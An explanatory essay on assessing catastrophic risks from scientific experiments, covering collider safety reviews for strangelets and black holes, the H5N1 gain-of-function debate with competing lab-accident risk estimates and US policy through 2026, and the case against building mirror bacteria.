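The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. It was built to recreate the hot matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. In 1999, before it started up, readers of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned another remote danger, from particles called strangelets. Johnson (2016) recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* how the resulting publicity led Brookhaven's director to commission a safety review from four physicists, including Wilczek.

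In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible catastrophes. The first was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They calculated that gravity in the collisions would be at most about 10^−22 times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to form one.

Another possibility was that empty space, like water, can exist in more than one state, and that its present state is not the most stable. A violent enough collision might then trigger a change to a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

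Jaffe and colleagues paid most attention to strangelets. Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. *Strange matter* would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. A negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until the whole Earth had become a dense ball about 100 metres in radius. This would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to have a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to expect strangelets to be negatively charged or the collider to produce them.

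### Evidence from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei. They have been colliding with one another and with planets and stars for billions of years. If each collision had a chance q of starting a catastrophe, N collisions would have started qN catastrophes on average. If none has occurred, q is unlikely to be much larger than 1/N.

This gives a very low limit on the danger of changing the state of empty space. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so its risk should be no more than about

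```
(2 × 10^11) / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36
```

Cosmic-ray collisions are a less direct comparison for strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on its surface about 10^28 times at energies comparable to those of older accelerators. But RHIC uses gold, which is far rarer than iron in cosmic rays. A strangelet created when a cosmic ray hit the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up before it stopped. In a collider, the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost stationary from the start.

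Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would leave strangelets moving slowly enough to survive and drift into the clouds where stars form. A dangerous strangelet would convert its star into strange matter, causing an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, so such strangelets must be rare. The three physicists concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

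This argument also has a gap, because strangelets that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before they reached a star could be dangerous on Earth and leave no trace in the sky. Kent (2000) examined such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* but noted that they do not weaken the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues reply that no limit can hold if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. They base their own case on theory and treat cosmic-ray evidence as additional support.

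### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, revived the fear of black holes because some theories suggested that it could make microscopic ones. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a new safety analysis, which Ord and colleagues describe as three arguments in sequence.

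Giddings and Mangano first argue that several different physical theories predict that black holes would evaporate rapidly. Even if that is wrong, a black hole would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous. If charged black holes were dangerous, those created by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it. Giddings and Mangano consider it unlikely that black holes could lose their charge but fail to evaporate.

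Giddings and Mangano also calculate how fast a stable, uncharged black hole would grow if both arguments failed. Under some theories, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth is expected to last. Under the others, it would grow quickly, but cosmic rays would already have created similar black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Those black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago, yet astronomers still see old white dwarfs and neutron stars. Giddings and Mangano conclude that there is no significant risk.

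### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent mainly criticized how the physicists interpreted their results. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that one of its calculations for the Moon left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent worked out that this calculation ruled out only risks above about 1 in 10,000. After hearing his criticism, the reviewers refined the calculation, removed the phrase and declined to say what risk was acceptable.

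Multiplying such limits by a population of six billion gives the largest expected number of deaths that each would allow:

| Evidence | Largest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least favourable assumptions, first version | 10^−4 | 600,000 |
| Moon, least favourable assumptions, revised version | 10^−5 | 60,000 |
| Stars, if the Earth's destruction is slow | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
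| Stars, main result | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 |
| Moon, most favourable assumptions, revised version | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |

These figures are only upper limits, so the true risk may be zero. But Kent argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether they would proceed if the risk were that high. He doubts that the government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The limits from the Moon are also not very strict, because a risk at the limit would mean one expected lunar disaster so far, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Limits with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

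Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a more obvious mistake when they wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their upper limit on the risk was about 2 × 10^−9 per year. A constant risk at that level would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years.

Kent compares these limits with British rules for nuclear waste. For some accidents that might kill about five people, the rules aim to keep the risk below one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to six billion people gives a limit of about 10^−15 per year. Kent then counts future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years and each lives for a century, the Earth's destruction would prevent 10^17 lives, which lowers the limit to about 10^−22 per year.

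De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the world's population. Others suggested that a collider is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. Kent puts the asteroid risk at roughly one in a billion per year, and replies that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

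A better objection is that research has benefits. Kent concedes that the chance of a discovery that saves many lives might be well above 10^−15, and his stricter limits could then prohibit worthwhile experiments. But anyone who makes this argument must accept that the risk needs justifying, whereas the public assurances about RHIC had presented it as negligible.

### When an agency judges its own experiment

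American regulators often act when a product or pollutant has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Johnson contrasts this with the Department of Energy, which started RHIC after a review put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000 in the worst case. The department owns the laboratory and regulates itself. According to the judge Richard Posner, every member of the review panel either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for their own theories. One of them, Jaffe, called the safety question absurd and said the director felt obliged to answer it to protect the laboratory's reputation.

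Johnson argues that the physicists receive a large share of the benefit while the rest of the world bears almost all the harm, even though the physicists would die along with everyone else. In a similar case, the astronaut Mike Mullane once stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck to watch the re-entry, although his job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch below. He found the view worth the extra danger to himself, but staying there also put the rest of the crew at risk.

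Compton had made a similar choice in 1942, when Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor under a football stadium in Chicago. Compton did not tell the university's president. He thought the president would have had to say no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

Opponents took RHIC to court, but no judge ruled on whether its risk was acceptable. Johnson wants courts to review such cases without simply deferring to the agency. By 2016 Brookhaven had extended the programme, increased the number of collisions many times over and started using copper and uranium, all without a new safety assessment.

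Johnson accepts that none of this shows that RHIC is dangerous. The conflict of interest matters most where the reviewers had to use their judgement, for example in treating iron as a good substitute for gold, and less for the arithmetic, which outsiders can check. Kent checked it, and the panel revised its report. But the collider was on a schedule, and Kent knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek fresh approval based on the revised version.

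### When the safety argument might be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. Readers also have to allow for a hidden flaw. The overall probability is the average of the risks with and without a flaw, weighted by how likely each case is:

```
P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound)
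               + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)
```

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the result is

```
10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.01 × 10^−7
```

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

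Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. For example, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity heats it, which was an error of theory. Castle Bravo was an error in the model. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculations are good enough, and calculation errors are independent of the others, then

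```
P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)
```

An analysis of biomedical papers gives a rough idea of how often serious flaws occur. It suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the strangelet argument based on supernovae has about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

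Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to CERN's collider. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They could find no good justification for such a low figure, and thought the existing report should not be the final word.

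Physicists can reply that a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make a collider dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues argue that the assumptions that would invalidate their evidence from cosmic rays would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Some physicists are also extremely confident that black holes from colliders pose no danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. It objects that such a number means little when the chance of an error in the estimate is so much larger.

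The disagreement comes down to how dangerous the collider would be if the safety argument were flawed. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk is as follows:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

A strangelet disaster would require four unlikely conditions, which is a good reason to choose one of the lower rows. But the estimates of how likely they are all rely on the same incomplete understanding of strange matter, so a single mistake could make several of the estimates too low.

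Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that this is harmless. They see no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Someone who gives their correction only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate in the first example from one in a billion to about one in 90 million.

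Backup arguments can reduce the risk if they don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose the argument that black holes evaporate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and each of two backup arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of failing if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all three fail is then 1 in 10 million. The supernova argument lacks this protection because every one of its steps must be correct.

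### Why past survival is weak evidence

Only people on surviving planets can ask whether natural collisions are dangerous. They would find their planet intact whether such collisions destroyed planets often or rarely, so the Earth's survival does not show that the collisions are harmless. The argument about empty space has the same problem, because nobody could observe the change and survive it. The problem matters less for distant stars, which could explode without killing the astronomers who watch them.

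Past experiments are also weak evidence of safety because the harm could be delayed, as with the collapse of an ice sheet. A strangelet might grow inside the Earth for years or centuries before anyone noticed. In 2014 Brookhaven staff nonetheless told Johnson that the programme was safe because there had been "no issue" with the collisions so far.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the age of the Earth to get around the first problem. Suppose that half of all habitable planets formed four billion years before the other half, and that intelligent life takes equally long to appear on each. If space changed its state at any given place once every billion years on average, a younger planet would have to escape this for four billion years longer than an older one. For every 100 older planets that survived long enough to have observers, only about 2 younger ones would (a ratio of e^−4).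 Almost all observers would then live on older planets, but only half would if such catastrophes never happened. Living on a younger planet is therefore evidence that these catastrophes are rare.

The Earth is younger than the average rocky planet. From estimates of when planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that natural catastrophes of this kind strike any given place less than about once in a billion years. Natural collisions far outnumber those in colliders, so their limit for colliders is lower. Ord and colleagues put it at less than one in a trillion per year. For 6.5 billion people, that means at most 0.0065 expected deaths per year, but the limit on the annual risk is still about a thousand times higher than Kent's limit of 10^−15.

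The result depends on this way of reasoning about observers and on a complex model of planet formation, so it could also be wrong. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the earlier argument. Their correction supported the conclusion that RHIC was safe, but the physicists who had approved the collider had not known about the gap in the earlier argument.

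## Making bird flu transmissible between mammals

The physicists who reviewed the colliders were judging a danger that might not exist, whereas flu pandemics are known to happen. In 2011, two groups of virologists revealed that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability naturally. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the research was supposed to help prevent.

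Even the critics' worst case, about 1.6 billion deaths, would leave most people alive, so it is not a fatal outcome in the strict sense. We can therefore treat the loss as finite and calculate an experiment's value in the ordinary way, though the two sides disagreed about almost every number in that calculation.

### What the experiments were meant to teach

H5N1, a bird flu virus, had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes fears that it might evolve to spread easily and remain just as lethal. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo asked whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and which genetic changes surveillance teams should watch for. Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers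 often use as stand-ins for humans. Biologists call work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability *gain-of-function* research.

The experiments showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, at least between ferrets. Critics conceded that only making such a virus could prove this. But Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, doubted that the proof had changed much. Experts had disagreed about the danger from H5N1 before the experiments, and one prominent sceptic still considered it unsettled afterwards because results in ferrets may not apply to people. Some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no discernible effect on preparations. A negative result would probably have changed little too, since failure in two laboratories would not show that the virus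 could never adapt in nature. The experiments reduced uncertainty but, if Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, did little to inform decisions about preparing for H5N1.

Officials did act on the answer to the second question. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the listed changes in viruses there, and used the list to judge the threat from another bird flu, H7N9. The tools that the CDC and the World Health Organization use to rank flu viruses also take into account spread between ferrets, according to Belser, Barclay and colleagues in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments*.

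It is less clear whether these decisions were better than the ones officials would otherwise have made. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so we cannot check whether the viruses ranked as dangerous really are. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, and surveillance based on that sign might have directed attention elsewhere. Officials who trust a list of warning signs too much can make worse decisions with it than without it, although by Good's theorem a free list cannot hurt those who know how unreliable it is.

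The results of these experiments could also be dangerous in themselves, because a description of how to make a virus more contagious might help someone who wants to cause a pandemic. A collider's data, by contrast, cannot help anyone build a black hole. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that a US government advisory board recommended that the two teams not publish their papers. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted more than eight months. Both papers eventually appeared, and their publication cannot be undone.

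### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the danger of an accident by multiplying four factors. For the first, they counted infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, in American laboratories registered to handle the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 4 cases in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year |
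| The infection spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% to 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% to 60% |

The first two factors give each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a year. With a world population of seven billion, the other two imply that a pandemic would kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby report 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake because it doesn't fit their final result. They conclude that a year of such work in one laboratory has an expected death toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million.

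They also used records from a US government institute's laboratories, where workers had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, which gives an expected 10,000 to over 10 million deaths for each year that one person works full-time.

These ranges are wide mostly because nobody could know the death rate of a virus that didn't exist yet. Lipsitch and Inglesby presented the calculation as an illustration for others to correct. The result might be too high, because most laboratories doing this work have extra protections and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, and some countries have laxer standards, so the risk could also be higher than calculated.

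### Once every 33 billion years

Fouchier accepted the invitation in January 2015. In a letter to the same journal, Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American records and adjusted them for the laboratory in Rotterdam. These are the adjustments, with the amount by which each one divides the risk:

| Reason for lowering the risk | Divides the risk by |
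|---|---|
| None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so at most one is counted | 4 |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 in the records | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure prevent 80% of the rest | 5 |
| A vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 |
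| Quarantine cuts the worker's contacts from about 100 to at most one | 100 |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets and spreads less well in people | 2 |

Together these divide the risk by about 40 million. Dividing Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate by that number gives one escape with onward spread every 33 billion years, a risk Fouchier called negligible. The lower infection rate reduces the risk by a factor of about 2,000, and the lower chance of onward spread reduces it by about 20,000. Three of the numbers behind the total reduction are round, one of 10 and two of 100, and together they contribute a factor of 100,000.

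Fouchier admitted that nobody had measured how well the safety measures worked, and called the factor of 10 a conservative assumption. In the letter, he also challenged the death toll because doctors may never hear about mild cases of H5N1, but he gave no alternative figure.

Some history supports Fouchier. In a decade of flu transmission studies, nobody had recorded a laboratory infection. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 11 reported infections in American laboratories from 2004 to 2010, none of which passed to another person. But none of the 11 involved a virus, so they are weak evidence about how a contagious flu would spread.

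### What survives of the adjustments

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) went through the adjustments one at a time in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, starting with the absence of viral infections. If an event has not happened in N years of observation, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had used. Viruses have infected workers in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and many infections go unreported.

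They called the factor of 10 for safety measures and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought some protections had been counted twice, because many workers in the original records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. They estimated that vaccination and treatment would reduce the amount of virus a worker shed by a factor of 5 to 8, instead of 100.

The adjustments also depend on the accident happening in a laboratory prepared for it. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. The people who received it had no reason to take special precautions. Quarantine also doesn't help if nobody notices the infection. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed until it has spread, even perfect quarantine of the other nine can only reduce the risk tenfold.

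If we remove the two factors the critics called arbitrary, use their lower figure for shedding, and accept the rest of Fouchier's table, the adjustments divide the risk by 2,000 to 3,000. With 1.6 billion deaths in the worst case, we would then expect 600 to 1,000 deaths per laboratory-year, compared with about 0.05 under all of Fouchier's adjustments. The dispute therefore depends mostly on three numbers that nobody had measured for this laboratory.

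Lipsitch and Inglesby also asked for Fouchier's risk estimate to account for the chance that the argument behind it was flawed, a correction Ord and colleagues had proposed for particle colliders. Even a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's own lowest estimate was right would raise the risk to about one in a million per year, about 30,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Their most interesting objection concerns the last row of the table. If viruses adapted to ferrets are less dangerous to people, the experiments are also less useful for identifying which viruses threaten people. Suppose that only a quarter of the strains made this way would be dangerous to humans. The risk would fall by three quarters but still be high by the critics' reckoning, and three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. Fouchier had already argued in the letter that virologists can still learn from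 animal studies how flu spreads, provided that they check the results before applying them to humans. That argument supports the research as basic science but weakens the case for using it in surveillance.

### The safer-alternative test

Deciding whether to do the experiments requires more than an accurate risk estimate. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) take their criterion from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of the ethics of experiments on people. An experiment that endangers human life must have humanitarian benefits that sufficiently offset the risk and that could not be obtained more safely. They argue that the ferret experiments fail this test because other approaches would do more to improve surveillance and vaccines.

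Lipsitch and Inglesby add that money spent on one project cannot be spent on others. In an invented example, a programme of flu research that includes a ferret experiment saves an average of 1,000 lives a year. If the programme would save 950 by dropping the experiment and spending the money on more treatment and surveillance work, the experiment adds 50 lives a year. It is worth doing only if it is expected to cause fewer than 50 deaths a year, however many lives its results help to save.

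Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that basic research often has benefits nobody foresees, but the research that the money would otherwise have paid for might have them too. Unforeseen benefits favour the dangerous experiment only if there is some reason to expect more of them from it than from the other research.

Defenders reply that safer substitutes cannot adequately answer some questions. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, summarise the defenders' position that the experiments are necessary because they reveal important aspects of how these pathogens cause disease, and that scientists can do them safely. The case is strongest where genes interact. The effect of one genetic change then depends on the rest of the virus, so testing changes separately may not show what they do together. But for the same reason,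 a result from one strain may not hold for the next one that surveillance teams find, which makes the dangerous experiment less useful too.

In *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) report that workshop participants from several sides of the debate agreed that research on infectious agents is necessary for monitoring and treating them. They also say that the contested experiments are a very small fraction of biological research. That limits how much research a ban would stop, but it doesn't show that these experiments are necessary.

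The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nothing fully replaces making the virus as a way to find out whether H5N1 can become contagious in mammals. But if the aim is to save people from flu, developing better vaccines is an alternative to the experiment, even though it would never settle that question. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises American rules for overlooking this broader comparison, because different experiments can serve the same values. The comparison suits a government that funds the research to protect the public, but it is harder to apply to basic science, where the knowledge itself is part of the aim.

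### What the Gryphon assessment could measure

In 2016 a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, completed a risk-benefit analysis of this research for the US government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents in such research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Adding deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged to be about as serious, doubles the risk. If a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, the worldwide risk is four times that, or 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

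This estimate is weaker for misuse than for accidents, because accidents leave records. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), notes that the risk of misuse is especially hard to estimate because nobody can predict what malicious people will do.

Gryphon produced no comparable figure for the benefits. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a persistent critic of the research, complains that the report dealt mainly with risks and never weighed them against the benefits. He calls those benefits "smoke" in *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). A more charitable explanation for the missing figure is that benefits are much harder to measure than risks. An analyst would have to estimate how likely a finding is to change a decision about vaccines or surveillance, how many lives the change would save, and how many of those lives safer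 research would have saved anyway.

One can still work out how large the benefits would have to be. Fouchier argues that natural pandemics are far more likely than laboratory ones, since they have occurred about once every 30 years, or 3.3% a year. This supports the research only if the research makes natural pandemics rarer or less deadly. If a laboratory pandemic would kill as many people as a natural one, the research must prevent one natural pandemic in 200 to break even at Gryphon's low estimate, and about one in four at the high estimate. At Fouchier's figure, almost any benefit would be enough. Under the safer-alternative test, a prevented pandemic counts only if other research would not have prevented it.

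### American rules from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for projects likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread between mammals through the air. About 18 NIH projects might have met that description. The wording referred only to hazard, but officials meant the pause to last while advisers worked out how to judge risks and benefits. The government accepted a delay in the hope of getting better information, as in the theory of quasi-option value. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) warned that a longer pause would make it more likely that important work would go undone or move elsewhere.

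The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework for research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible or virulent. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* lists the principles in the accompanying guidance. Reviewers had to find that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and that no feasible, equally effective method could "address the same question" with less risk. Reviewers therefore had to weigh the value of learning explicitly, but they compared only ways of answering the same question, which is the narrowness that Evans criticises. Outsiders also had difficulty checking these judgements, and Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, urged the government to publish its reviews in advance.

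A 2024 policy combined this framework with older rules for *dual-use* research, whose results could be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. It still called for assessing benefits as well as risks. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the 2024 policy as based mainly on lists of pathogens.

In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a stricter policy. At the signing, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that this research "does not protect us from pandemics" (Reason, 2025). If he is right, the research has almost no learning value and does not justify any serious risk. But he was judging the whole category, while the 2017 reviewers had to judge each project. The order's deadlines passed without a new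 policy.

The United States Government (2026) finally issued the policy on 20 July 2026. The government now refuses to fund research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more transmissible and changing which hosts it can infect. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) interprets the policy as prohibiting experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

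What an experiment could teach counts for less than it did in 2017. A footnote to the definition says that officials should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm, but it doesn't mention a better understanding of how viruses spread. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the government's preparedness office, describes the banned work as having the highest risks "without commensurate benefits", but the policy gives no method for comparing risks and benefits.

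Projects that could lead to a banned outcome can still receive funding after an independent body has reviewed them. Researchers must submit a full assessment of risks and benefits, but the body's main task is to make sure the project will not become banned research. If the work may have become banned research, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy does not repeat the 2017 requirement to show that no safer method would work, although the review body could include it in its own criteria.

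The boundary between the two categories therefore matters, and it depends on phrases such as "substantial risk" and "could potentially". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reported a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks.

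The policy requires the review body to be created by 18 October 2026 and the funding agencies to issue guidance by 17 November, although another passage gives the agencies until 16 January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has already flagged stay on hold until both the review body and the guidance are in place. The ban applies only to federal funding. The government says stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. In a summary dated 17 November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described rules for privately funded work as something officials would explore.

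## Research towards mirror bacteria

Nobody has ever made a mirror bacterium, a living cell built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Some biologists who once hoped to build one now want to stop anyone from doing so, because they fear it could spread worldwide and kill people, animals and plants. The surest way to find out whether it could do so would be to build one, which is what they want to prevent. Some smaller experiments pose a milder form of the same problem, because they would help show how dangerous the cell is but also make it easier to build.

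### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called *chirality*. Living things build their DNA and RNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. How molecules interact depends largely on their shape, so a natural enzyme that cuts ordinary DNA cannot cut the mirror version.

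Chemists can already make mirror versions of large proteins and long stretches of DNA. The body has difficulty breaking these molecules down and its immune system often fails to react to them, so they could serve as long-lasting drugs. A whole mirror cell is far harder to make, and nobody can yet build even an ordinary cell from non-living parts. Evolution could not produce a mirror cell, because it works in small steps and all of a cell's molecules would have to be reversed at once. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues estimated in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

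### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

On its own, a mirror bacterium would work just like the natural bacterium it was copied from, but it would interact differently with other living things. Immune systems detect many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and one important defence cuts up foreign proteins and displays the pieces. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

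Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. People born without one important immune pathway often die young, and mirror bacteria might impair several pathways at once, according to James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to discuss these risks. He spoke at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Because animals share many of these defences, the same bacterium might infect a wide range of species, and perhaps plants too.

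Outside the body, viruses and other predators limit bacterial populations. Natural viruses would almost certainly be unable to infect a mirror bacterium, and many other predators might be unable to digest it. Many common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version might not starve even though much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness.

Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they do not claim that a disaster would follow. They argue that even a mirror bacterium with fewer hosts could do irreversible harm. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest, field and ocean.

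### Why some of its pursuers stopped

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published this warning in *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the report recommended that funders not support mirror life research and that scientists pause it. The group included some who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

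A University of Minnesota researcher describes this change of mind in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. She had been working on one part of the problem, making mirror versions of large biological molecules, and lacked the expertise to judge what a mirror cell might do to ecosystems or human health. She learned of the danger only because she also worked on biosafety and was invited to the early discussions. When the participants could not think of a sure way to make mirror life safe, she began to argue against creating it. She thinks scientists were lucky to catch the problem in time.

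Adamala and colleagues considered two kinds of safeguard. Scientists could keep mirror bacteria in secure laboratories, or engineer them to need a substance that does not exist in nature. But laboratories have accidents, and the bacteria could evolve to live without the substance. More importantly, someone else could remove the safeguards or use the published methods to build a version without them. The flu researchers' critics mostly worried about accidents, but a laboratory that never had one could still cause a catastrophe by showing others how to make mirror bacteria.

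The expected benefits were small by comparison. Mirror bacteria might make mirror-image drugs, but chemists can make these in other ways, so the project fails the safer-alternative test. An article in Think Global Health stated its authors' belief that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

### Doubts about the threat

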